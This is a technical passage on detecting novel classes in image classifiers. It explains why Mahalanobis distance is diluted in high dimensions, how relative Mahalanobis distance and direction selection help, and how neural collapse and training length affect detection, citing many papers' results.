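Suppose the features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and a novel class has the same spread but a mean shifted by a vector of length $d$. For known images, the squared distance has mean $D$ and variance $2D$. For novel images, it has mean $D+d^2$ and variance $2D+4d^2$. If one image of each kind is picked at random, the difference between their squared distances has mean $d^2$ and variance $4D+4d^2$. Treating that difference as Gaussian gives

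$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{4D+4d^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The table shows what happens to a shift of four standard deviations, so $d^2=16$.

| Dimensions | Mean squared distance, known / novel | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 / 26 | 94% | 21% |
| 512 | 512 / 528 | 64% | 87% |
| 2,048 | 2,048 / 2,064 | 57% | 92% |

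A detector that measured distance only along the shift would have an AUROC of 99.5% in all three cases. To keep the AUROC at 94% with 512 dimensions, the squared shift $d^2$ would have to be about 76 instead of 16. The $d^2$ needed for a given AUROC grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions.

A simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) agrees closely with this formula. They placed two known classes at −1 and +1 along the first of 1,024 dimensions and two novel classes at −3 and +3, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. Each novel class is eight standard deviations from the nearest known one, so $d^2=64$ and the formula gives 83.4%, compared with the 83.13% they measured.

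A detector also has to estimate $\Sigma$, which can weaken detection further. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, kept the length of the shift fixed while raising the number of dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions, with 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score fell to about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80% on the same data using Euclidean distances. Dilution affects Euclidean distance too when every direction has equal variance, so the extra loss probably came from the covariance estimate. The difference was much smaller on real images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers scored 90.5%, and its local-outlier counterpart scored 92.4%.

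### Subtracting the background

Ren and colleagues found the same problem in a Wide ResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Along the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, the novel images lay clearly further from the class means than the known ones did. Along the remaining directions, the two groups had similar average distances, but these distances still made up a large part of the total distance.

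Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

$$\text{RMD}_c(h)=\text{MD}_c(h)-(h-\mu_G)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_G),\qquad S_{\text{RMD}}(x)=-\min_c \text{RMD}_c(h).$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of the features around the global mean $\mu_G$. If $p_c$ is the density of class $c$ and $p_0$ is the density of the background Gaussian, which is fitted to all the training data, then $\log\big(p_c(h)/p_0(h)\big)$ equals $-\tfrac12\text{RMD}_c(h)$ plus a constant. The score therefore depends on how much better the class density fits the input than the background density does.

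Uninformative directions cancel because the two covariances differ only by the scatter of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,\qquad B=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

If the features are rescaled so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, $B$ adds no variance in any direction where all the class means coincide. Both distances then use a variance of 1 and measure from the same point in that direction. Displacing the input by $a$ along it contributes $a^2$ to each distance, which the subtraction cancels. Only directions in which the class means differ remain, and $C$ class means can differ in at most $C-1$ independent directions. For CIFAR-100 that limit is 99, not far from the 120 directions that Ren and colleagues picked out by eye.

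The background Gaussian is wide in a direction that separates the classes, so subtracting the background distance removes little there. In the simulation, a novel input at +3 has a squared distance along the first dimension of 64 from the nearest class and 8.5 from the background, a difference of 55.5. For known inputs, the difference averages zero. The subtraction almost cancels the contribution of the other 1,023 dimensions, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

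The subtraction removes useful evidence along with the noise if a novel class differs from the known ones only in directions where the class means coincide. In the earlier example with three species, the house number had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 129, of which 64 came from the third coordinate, which was the same for all three class means. Relative distance leaves out that coordinate and gives about 65. That is still more than enough to reject the house number, but an input that was unusual only in the third coordinate would not be detected.

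### Where relative distance helps

Ren and colleagues compared the two distances on networks trained from scratch, pretrained networks used unchanged, and pretrained networks trained further (fine-tuned) on the known classes. The table gives AUROC, with plain Mahalanobis distance first in each pair.

| Network | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 novel | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 74.91 / 81.01 | 88.49 / 89.71 |
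| Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.19 / 79.91 | 84.88 / 89.73 |
| BiT ResNet-50, pretrained only | 81.37 / 84.60 | 86.70 / 89.87 |
| CLIP, pretrained only | 71.40 / 81.83 | 83.57 / 91.19 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42 / 93.09 | 99.87 / 98.82 |

For the Wide ResNet, the improvement only brings the distance score roughly level with MSP, which is computed from the classifier's own outputs. MSP reaches 80.14% and 89.27% on the two pairs.

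The gain is five times larger with CIFAR-100 as the known set than with CIFAR-10, and the results Ren and colleagues got from the background distance alone suggest why. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the background distance had an AUROC of 52.88%, so subtracting it removed almost nothing but noise. With CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 83.81%, so it contained a good deal of the signal, and subtracting it removed some of that signal too.

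Relative distance made the fine-tuned transformer slightly worse. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning with labels removes most of the uninformative variation, leaving little for relative distance to cancel. The plain score rose from 67.19% to 94.42% after fine-tuning, which supports this, although fine-tuning may have improved the features in other ways too. The pattern was the same on a text benchmark for detecting user requests of an unknown type. Relative distance raised AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0% on a pretrained language model, but after fine-tuning both distances scored about 98%.

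Larger tests on ImageNet show the same pattern. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found the largest gains on models that were pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across twelve models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, plain and relative distance had the same average FPR95, 37.2%. Li and colleagues also found that relative distance helped ResNets but made little difference on ImageNet transformers, or even hurt them. Part of the reason may be the number of feature dimensions. The means of 1,000 classes can span 999 directions, but a ViT-B feature has only 768 dimensions, so there may be no direction in which the background cancels exactly. A ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 dimensions, which leaves more than a thousand such directions.

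### Which directions to keep

A more direct way to reduce noise is to leave some directions out of the sum. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) had already defined such a score in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* Their partial Mahalanobis distance adds up the terms for a chosen set of eigenvectors, but their experiment supported almost the opposite choice from the one the CIFAR-100 result suggests.

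They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the novel images. The nine directions with the most variance gave an AUROC of 88.09%, and the other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly better than all 512 (93.92%). The directions that were best for detecting house numbers were of little use for classification. In a separate experiment, a simple classifier fitted to the leading nine principal components of the features was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one fitted to the remaining 503 was only 20.5% accurate.

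Ren and colleagues tested the partial distance with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. When they added directions starting from the one with the most variance, AUROC rose to 79.72% with 76 directions and then fell. When they started from the direction with the least variance and left out the top directions, AUROC dropped. This is compatible with the result for house numbers if house numbers move features away from the region that the training classes occupy, while CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles land among those classes but at slightly wrong positions.

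However, this account does not always hold. If far inputs always differed mainly in the directions that relative distance cancels, relative distance should do worse than the plain version on far sets. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results, it did better on the far sets for all three training datasets, by 2.5 to 13.5 points, evidently because removing noise helped more than losing signal hurt.

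Recent detectors disagree about which end to keep:

- Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, drop the lowest-variance directions. They keep enough of the others to explain 99% of the variance, or 95% if the eigenvalues fall off slowly, so the choice needs no novel images. With three pretrained image models and four known datasets, the method beat both plain Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. On near sets it beat plain Mahalanobis by only 0.3 to 3.1 points. For OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet, near AUROC rose from 64.0% to 65.8%, while far AUROC rose from 77.4% to 82.5%.
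- *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) keeps only the lowest-variance directions, on the grounds that training data hardly ever move along them and any movement there is suspicious.
- *MaRS* (2026) supports the second view with medical images. With tumour-cell images as the known data, the deviations of novel images, relative to ordinary variation, were 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones.

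Which directions help also depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues added directions from either end of the variance spectrum for several ImageNet models and measured FPR95 at each step. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. One transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best with mainly low-variance directions. A large average separation along many directions didn't guarantee a low FPR95. One model had stronger separation than a related model in most directions but did no better, and sometimes did worse.

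### Choosing directions with the answers

Li and colleagues measured how much the irrelevant directions hurt detection by using the novel images to help choose which directions to keep. They computed principal components from the known and novel features together, kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, and reported the Mahalanobis score's highest AUROC among these options. Across two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, this raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear oracle. Because the score and the features were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that dilution is a major cause of missed detections in these networks.

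The improvement didn't carry over to other novel images. With a small transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 components that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made the detector significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues conclude that no method can reliably pick the relevant directions from known data alone. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that no single small set of directions suits all novel data. A tester who mainly expects close relatives of the known classes may still find directions that work for many of them.

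*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) selects directions earlier, during training, when the network learns a relevant subset of feature dimensions for each class. This requires retraining, and because training still selects each subset to separate known classes, it may not be the right subset for detecting an unknown class.

### A worse model that detects better

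Fitting the covariance more closely to the training features can make the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting unfamiliar classes. The score models those features as a set of Gaussian clouds. Using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues moved the covariance in steps from the one estimated from the data towards the identity matrix, at which point the score becomes Euclidean distance. With each step, the Gaussians fitted the known images less well, but the score detected ImageNet-OOD better.

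The eigenvalues suggest how this can happen. Replace $\Sigma$ with $(1-\tau)\Sigma+\tau I$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. The average contribution of direction $i$ for known images changes from 1 to

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{(1-\tau)\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a direction of variance 1 contributes 1, but a direction of variance 0.01 contributes only 0.09. Suppose a network has 20 directions of variance 1 and 500 of variance 0.01, and a novel class differs by $d^2=16$ within the first 20. By the same approximation, AUROC rises from 64% to 90%. If the novel class instead differs by the same number of standard deviations within the other 500, AUROC falls from 64% to 56%. A worse fit therefore helps only when the novel class differs in the high-variance directions.

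The experiment covers one network and one novel set, and the plain Mahalanobis score is unusually poor on ImageNet ResNets. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusting the covariance also improved both plain and relative distance on near sets, with a ResNet-18.

### Relative distance as the odds of a new class

Relative distance began as a practical correction, but it also has a probabilistic justification. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always leaves some probability for a cluster nobody has seen. The odds that an input belongs to a known class are

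$$\frac{\sum_c N_c\,p(h\mid c)}{\alpha\,p(h\mid\text{new})},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how readily the model expects new classes. Assume that all classes share a covariance, that their means come from one broad Gaussian, and that each class has plenty of training images. Linderman and colleagues prove that the logarithm of these odds then stays close to minus half the smallest relative distance, up to constants and an error of at most about $\log C$.

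The proof makes explicit the model's assumption that a new class comes from the same population as the known ones, as a 151st bird species would. This assumption fits new classes that resemble the known ones well, but it fits images of house numbers poorly.

The Bayesian model also allows each class to have its own covariance. On ImageNet features from a ViT-B/16, the class covariances differed by more than chance would explain. But a full covariance in 768 dimensions requires estimating 295,296 separate entries per class, so Linderman and colleagues shared information across classes and also tried simpler versions that ignore correlations between directions. The table gives their AUROC on near sets.

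| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 85.41 | 58.86 | 78.97 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.83 | 80.17 | 80.03 |
| Own full covariance per class | 90.63 | 79.22 | 70.66 |
| Own variances per class, scaled together | 88.30 | 78.05 | 80.98 |

The largest of these gains over relative distance is about one point. The version that achieves this on ImageNet loses almost two points on far sets and about four points of classification accuracy. The full version does badly on ImageNet, probably because it has too many parameters to estimate. On CIFAR-100, subtracting the background provides nearly all of the available improvement, and modelling each class more closely adds nothing.

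### Checking a bird classifier for dilution

A tester can check for dilution by computing each term of the Mahalanobis sum, measured from the sparrow mean, for held-out photographs of a listed sparrow and an unlisted bunting. Averaging each term separately for each species shows which terms differ between them. The baseline for each term is the held-out sparrows' average, which can be well above 1.

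The next step is to add up the terms from the highest-variance direction downwards, then from the lowest upwards, and compute the AUROC after each addition. A curve that peaks early and then declines indicates dilution. If the curve keeps rising to the end, the later directions contain useful signal and dropping them would lower the AUROC. If it stays near 50% in both orders, the bunting is no further from the sparrow mean than other sparrows are, and the oracle can show whether the features distinguish the two species at all.

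Finding the peak requires knowing the answers, so the tester should choose the number of directions using the species set aside for tuning. If the best number is 40 for buntings and 600 for warblers, no fixed cut-off will suit both, and relative distance is safer because it has no such setting.

Relative distance reduces this dilution but doesn't eliminate it. With 150 listed species and 2,048 feature dimensions, it keeps 149 directions. If the listed species are well separated and a novel species differs by $d^2=16$ within those directions, the formula gives an AUROC of about 73%. That is much better than the 57% for all 2,048 dimensions, but still far below the 99.5% possible for a detector that measures only the direction in which the novel species differs.

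## What late training removes from the features

Relative distance discards directions in which the class means coincide. Training that continues long enough does something similar to the features themselves. Once neural collapse is complete, the features of training photographs from 150 listed species differ in at most 149 of a network's 2,048 dimensions. Those features no longer contain information about lighting, pose or any bill shape not needed to predict the labels. Whether collapse hurts or helps a detector depends largely on whether this information also disappears from the features of an unlisted bird.

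### Collapse in training images and in novel images

*Beyond the Class Subspace* gives a simple case in which the features of novel inputs lose the same variation. The input is $x=ya+s$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes, $a$ is the direction that separates them, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label and perpendicular to $a$. The network is a single matrix $A$, so the feature is $h=Ax$, and training adds a penalty on large weights to the usual loss. Responding to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best $A$ maps those directions to zero. If a novel input differs from a familiar one by a vector $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta=0$ and the two inputs have identical features.

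The argument works because one matrix acts on every input, whereas a deep network can treat different inputs differently. Suppose that no listed bird has a bill thicker than 8 mm and that one coordinate of the feature equals $\max(0,t-8)$, where $t$ is the bill's thickness in millimetres. The coordinate is zero for every training photograph, so it doesn't prevent complete collapse, but an unlisted bunting with a 10 mm bill gets a value of 2 and would be detectable from the residual. Training doesn't encourage such a coordinate, but one might remain from pretraining.

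A tester can find out which case applies by measuring how much of each feature lies outside the subspace spanned by the centred class means. If $P$ projects onto that subspace, the outside energy is $\|(I-P)(h-\mu_G)\|^2$. If novel images have no more outside energy than held-out photographs of listed species, they have collapsed along with the known ones.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* makes such a comparison for ResNet-50 networks trained on specialised datasets. On the six datasets with the most severe collapse, novel inputs had more outside energy on average than known ones in 28 of 30 train-test splits. Novel inputs therefore usually keep some variation that known ones lack. But the count doesn't measure how large the difference is, and two averages can differ even when the distributions overlap almost completely.

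### Effects on the residual and the Mahalanobis distance

How well the residual separates known from novel images depends on how much collapse shrinks the outside energy of each group. If collapse divides the outside energy of known images by 100 and that of novel images by only 10, the residual separates them better than before. If it divides both by 100, the ranking stays the same. ViM's constant $\alpha$ grows as the average training residual falls, which compensates for the change in scale.

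The Mahalanobis distance adapts by dividing by the variance in each direction, but implementations often limit this adjustment. Complete collapse makes $\Sigma$ impossible to invert, so they add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every eigenvalue. A displacement $a$ along a direction with variance $\lambda$ then contributes $a^2/(\lambda+\varepsilon)$ to the squared distance. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, a displacement of 0.001 contributes at most 0.1, even if the training features don't vary at all in that direction.

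For norm and angle scores, the more important question is where novel features lie relative to the class means.

### Between the class means or perpendicular to them

NECO assumes that novel features become, on average, perpendicular to every class mean. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, object that near novel inputs may instead lie between the directions of known classes. Suppose a centred feature is a blend of two collapsed class means, with weight $\lambda$ on one and $1-\lambda$ on the other. If every centred mean has length $m$, the squared length of the blend is

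$$m^2\left[1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{C}{C-1}\right],$$

because the cosine between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$. The blend is therefore always shorter than a class mean. The table gives the values for 150 species.

| Weight on the closer class | Length relative to a class mean | Cosine to the closer mean | NECO ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
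| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

A blend of class means lies in the subspace they span, so NECO and the residual score it as fully familiar. The norm and the angle to the nearest class can detect it only if known features are close enough to full collapse. Features of held-out photographs of listed birds vary in length, so one that is 10% shorter than average may be ordinary.

The geometric argument is correct, but there is little evidence that near novel images behave like blends of the training classes. Wang and colleagues cite two methods that train networks on mixtures of images from different classes, but this doesn't measure where the features of unfamiliar images lie. The features of a bunting that resembles only one sparrow class in the training set would probably lie near that class's mean, so the feature norm would be little help in detecting it.

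Their own detector offers a partial test. During training, it blends features from different classes and teaches the network to give the blends smaller norms, and at test time it uses an ordinary score. If near novel images behaved like the blends, the norm should work well as that score. On the near sets, the norm's AUROC was 92.4% for CIFAR-10, but 74.8% for ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and 43.1% for CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. With the same training, the entropy of the class probabilities reached 83.1% on CIFAR-100.

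### The case for collapse on near test sets

NECO and NCI are the main detectors designed to benefit from collapse. Wang and colleagues ran NECO on ResNet-18 networks. The table compares NECO's near and far AUROC with that of the nearest-neighbour score.

| Training classes | NECO, near / far | Nearest neighbour, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 / 95.3 | 90.7 / 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9 / 64.8 | 80.0 / 82.8 |
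| ImageNet-200 | 55.9 / 81.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

NECO's small lead on the near CIFAR-10 sets is well within its standard deviation of 2.6 points over three runs. With more classes, NECO does much worse than the nearest-neighbour score, especially on near sets.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. NECO beats MSP by 15 points on Textures (95.7% against 80.4%) but trails it by 10 on NINCO (74.0% against 83.8%). It also trails by 19 points on iNaturalist plants, so it isn't reliably good on far sets either. These are all convolutional networks, and NECO has a different form for vision transformers, which may do better.

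The near results are less extreme for NCI, which uses the feature's length and its angle to the predicted class's weight vector. In Kim and Yoon's results, it scored about one point higher than MSP for a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested it on eight specialised datasets, withholding about a third of the classes from each. With ResNet-50, NCI reached 83.7% on images from unrelated datasets, ahead of all four logit-based scores. On withheld classes it reached 70.4%, the lowest of eight scores, although the others were only slightly higher, at 71.8% to 73.7%. Collapse may well help these detectors with far inputs, but the near results give little reason to prefer them.

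### Training sets from a single field

*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses the term "domain-sensitivity collapse" for a problem in networks trained on images from one field, such as tissue slides. Training tends to suppress information about the general look of a tissue slide, which every class shares, so the network's features may not distinguish a satellite photograph from a tissue slide.

The paper measures collapse in two ways. The within-class share is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)$, the fraction of the total feature variance that comes from scatter around the class means. The effective rank is

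$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big),$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Variance spread evenly over four directions gives an effective rank of 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6.

The table lists both measures for ResNet-50, whose features have 2,048 dimensions. The last column is the share of images from known classes that the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of images from withheld classes, so lower is better.

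| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share | Known images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 41% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 77% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 75% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 51% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 91% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 71% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 58% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 83% |

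For the first six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes. Yoga's features scatter widely within each class, but almost entirely along a few directions, so a tester needs to measure both the scatter and the effective rank.

The detector does no better on rocks and waste, the two datasets whose features have collapsed least. It wrongly flags an average of 71% of known images on those two and 68% on the other six. Colon tissue has the smallest within-class share and the best result. These results are not what we would expect if collapse were the main reason for missing withheld classes. They don't rule out collapse as a cause, though, because the datasets also differ in how hard their classes are to tell apart. The rock classifier, for example, is only 67% accurate.

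A better test, which the paper runs, changes the amount of collapse while keeping the dataset fixed. It adds a second training target, made from DINOv2 features with the directions that separate the class means removed. The effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. Averaged over the eight datasets, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 91.2% to 95.6% on unrelated images and from 72.4% to 77.6% on withheld classes. The nearest-neighbour score gained less than a point on withheld classes. This supports the idea that suppressed directions matter for the Mahalanobis score, but DINOv2 also supplied information that the original training might never have provided, so preventing collapse may not account for the whole gain.

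### What the information-theoretic account predicts

*Domain Feature Collapse*, by Yang and colleagues, proves that idealised training discards the general appearance that all the classes share. This theorem mainly concerns far inputs. A withheld tissue type has the same general appearance as the listed types, so a network that retained this information perfectly could still accept it.

For near classes, the more important losses are details that were redundant in training, such as a bill shape that adds nothing when the breast pattern already identifies the class. Idealised training would discard those details too, but ordinary training may keep some of them.

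Yang and colleagues extend the theory to partial collapse with Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information. Suppose half the inputs come from the training field and half from elsewhere, and a detector guesses which with error rate $e$. The features must then contain at least

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about the answer, out of a possible 1. The paper reports an FPR95 of 0.9% on unrelated images for a nearest-neighbour score on unmodified DINOv2 features and 38.9% for a ResNet-50 trained further on each dataset. Averaging each figure with the 5% error set by the threshold gives error rates of about 3% and 22%, and therefore minimums of about 0.81 and 0.24 bits.

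Yang and colleagues also infer from poor detection that the features contain little information. This doesn't follow, because the 0.24 bits is a minimum and the ResNet-50 features could contain far more information than the detector used. A linear oracle is a better check of how much they contain.

### Small deviations beside large variances

Peng and colleagues argue that collapse can hide a difference that the features still contain. They divide the variance in the leading directions by the variance in all the others. For a Wide ResNet, this ratio is 28 on CIFAR-10 and 490 on CIFAR-100, so the leading directions hold about 96.6% and 99.8% of the variance. The ratio also rises with the number of directions counted as leading, so the higher ratio on CIFAR-100 doesn't by itself prove that its features have collapsed further.

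An invented example shows how this could affect the nearest-neighbour score. Suppose a known image typically lies 0.30 from its neighbours in the leading directions, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.02 from them in the remaining directions, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A novel image lies the same 0.30 away in the leading directions but 0.05 away in the others. Its total distance is 0.304, compared with 0.301 for the known image, and this difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation between known images. In the remaining directions alone, its distance is 15 standard deviations above the typical value for known images.

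Their detector, D-KNN, therefore computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part, rescales each distance by its mean and spread on training images, and averages the two. For the CIFAR-100 network tested on handwritten digits, this lowers FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%. But on a DenseNet, another convolutional network, it raises FPR95 on the digits from 1.6% to 5.5%.

Masking by large variances can't fully explain the failure. With the Wide ResNet, the Mahalanobis score accepts all the digits even though it gives low-variance directions full weight, and ViM accepts 97.0% even though it measures the residual directly. Energy accepts only 0.01%, so the failure is specific to certain scores, and the network's outputs clearly separate digits from photographs.

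The CIFAR tests use no near classes. On ImageNet, D-KNN raises AUROC on NINCO from 86.1% to 89.1%, which is encouraging for near detection, but lowers it on ImageNet-O, another difficult set, from 84.0% to 79.1%.

### A loss that tightens the clusters

If collapse causes missed detections, tightening the clusters should cause more of them. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each feature towards the centre of its class. The detector was a small network that took as input the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the class probabilities. It was trained on known images, noise and, in most versions, some house numbers. The table gives accuracy and AUROC from one run of each version.

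| Version | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 subset | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, CenterLoss | 93.4% | 89.6% | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| Two layers, no CenterLoss | 93.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Last layer only, CenterLoss | 93.5% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 98.6% |

Removing CenterLoss raised average AUROC over the three novel sets from 93.7% to 94.8%. Five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so a single run without it is weak evidence of an improvement. The gain on the CIFAR-100 subset is somewhat more convincing, because the standard deviation there was only 0.4 points. But the 50 classes Ray chose for that subset, such as flowers and household items, have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't test classes that resemble the training classes.

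Adding features from an earlier layer helped with house numbers and noise but made almost no difference on the CIFAR-100 subset. This fits Ray's explanation that the earlier layer mostly contributes texture and colour. The result gives no reason to expect the extra layer to help with a bunting photographed in the same style as the listed birds.

Supervised contrastive training, which also pulls images of a class together, gives a more relevant result because *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested it on withheld classes. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 60.2% after this training and 72.4% after ordinary training, while the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was almost unchanged, at 72.7% and 72.2%. The training schedules also differed, so the loss may not be the only cause of the drop, but the features evidently still contained a signal that the Mahalanobis score did not capture.

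### Detection at different stages of training

Ren and colleagues tracked the Mahalanobis score while training a small convolutional network to classify genetic sequences. At step 50,000, the score's AUROC was 66.19%, with training accuracy of 88.59% and test accuracy of 82.20%. By step 500,000, AUROC had fallen to 53.10%, although training accuracy had risen to 99.96% and test accuracy to 85.71%.

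Relative Mahalanobis distance improved over the same period and ended at 68.98%, so the final features still separated known from novel sequences, but the plain score had become a worse measure of that separation. Further training of BERT, a language model pretrained here on genetic data, gave a less clear result. The plain score peaked at 77.49% and ended at 55.87%, while relative distance ended at 72.04%. Because the final relative distance result is below the plain score's peak, training may also have removed some useful information.

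Ren and colleagues didn't measure collapse, so its role is a guess. A plausible explanation is that the training features tightened more than the features of new inputs did. Suppose that in 400 directions the training features have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the features of new inputs, from both known and novel classes, have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each direction then adds about 100 to the squared distance of a new input, and the total varies by about 2,800 from one input to the next. A class difference that adds 16 in another direction would be too small to detect against that variation. If new inputs scattered as little as the training ones, the total would vary by only about 28. Relative distance would cancel most of this noise if the class means coincided in those 400 directions.

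More training can also improve detection. When Ren and colleagues trained a vision transformer further on CIFAR images, it became much better, with the same plain score, at detecting unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes.

### What to measure on one's own model

The owner of a bird classifier can save about ten checkpoints during training and run the same measurements on each. They should compute the within-class share separately for training photographs and for held-out photographs of the same species. If it falls to 2% for the training photographs but stays at 30% for the held-out ones, $\Sigma$ no longer describes the features of new photographs of those species. Refitting $\Sigma$ on a separate set of photographs of the listed birds, large enough to estimate it reliably, would show whether this mismatch is hurting the detector.

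The effective rank measures how many directions the features still use. For 150 species, a value near 149 together with a small within-class share indicates strong collapse. The tester should then compare the outside energy of each unlisted species with that of held-out listed birds, because an unlisted bunting may have collapsed onto the sparrows even if an unlisted owl has not collapsed onto any listed species.

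At each checkpoint, the tester also needs the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score, relative distance and the linear oracle for every unlisted species. If the plain score's AUROC falls while the oracle's stays level, a different score may recover the loss. If the oracle's AUROC falls too, and a small nonlinear classifier shows the same drop, later training has probably removed the difference between that species and the training classes, and an earlier checkpoint is worth trying. If all three AUROCs rise, there is no reason to stop early, even if the features look collapsed.

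Researchers should choose the checkpoint using the species set aside for tuning, and should plot the curves from several training runs. The plain score varies enough between runs that a two-point dip in one run may be noise.

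## Whether a more accurate classifier detects novel classes better

The owner of a bird classifier can measure its accuracy without photographs of unlisted species, so if accuracy also predicted how well the classifier detects those species, much of the testing described so far would be unnecessary. Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers usually do detect novel classes better, even though a network that fits its training classes very closely may have overfitted to them. The relationship holds up fairly well, but it is looser than it looks in their best-known figure, and they measured it mainly with scores computed from the logits.

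### The correlation

Vaze and colleagues first tested a small convolutional network on the standard open-set benchmarks, which withhold some classes of handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. They used ordinary training with MSP as the score, and two versions of ARPL, which learns a point in feature space to represent everything outside each class. Across datasets and methods, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

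They then tested ready-made ImageNet networks from several families on the Easy and Hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The correlation between accuracy and detection of novel classes was 0.88 on the Hard split and 0.63 on the Easy one. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99 on Hard and 1.00 on Easy. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included classes from the splits that were meant to be novel.

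If accuracy helps, better training should improve even the simplest detector. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones, most papers quoted an AUROC of 57.7% for MSP. Vaze and colleagues reached 83.0% with better training and the maximum logit as the score, beating the best specialised method at the time (79.3%). Part of that gain came from correcting a weak baseline, since the networks behind the 57.7% figure were trained for only 30 epochs. The table shows the maximum logit's AUROC as they added improvements.

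| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger image augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, learning-rate warm-up | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

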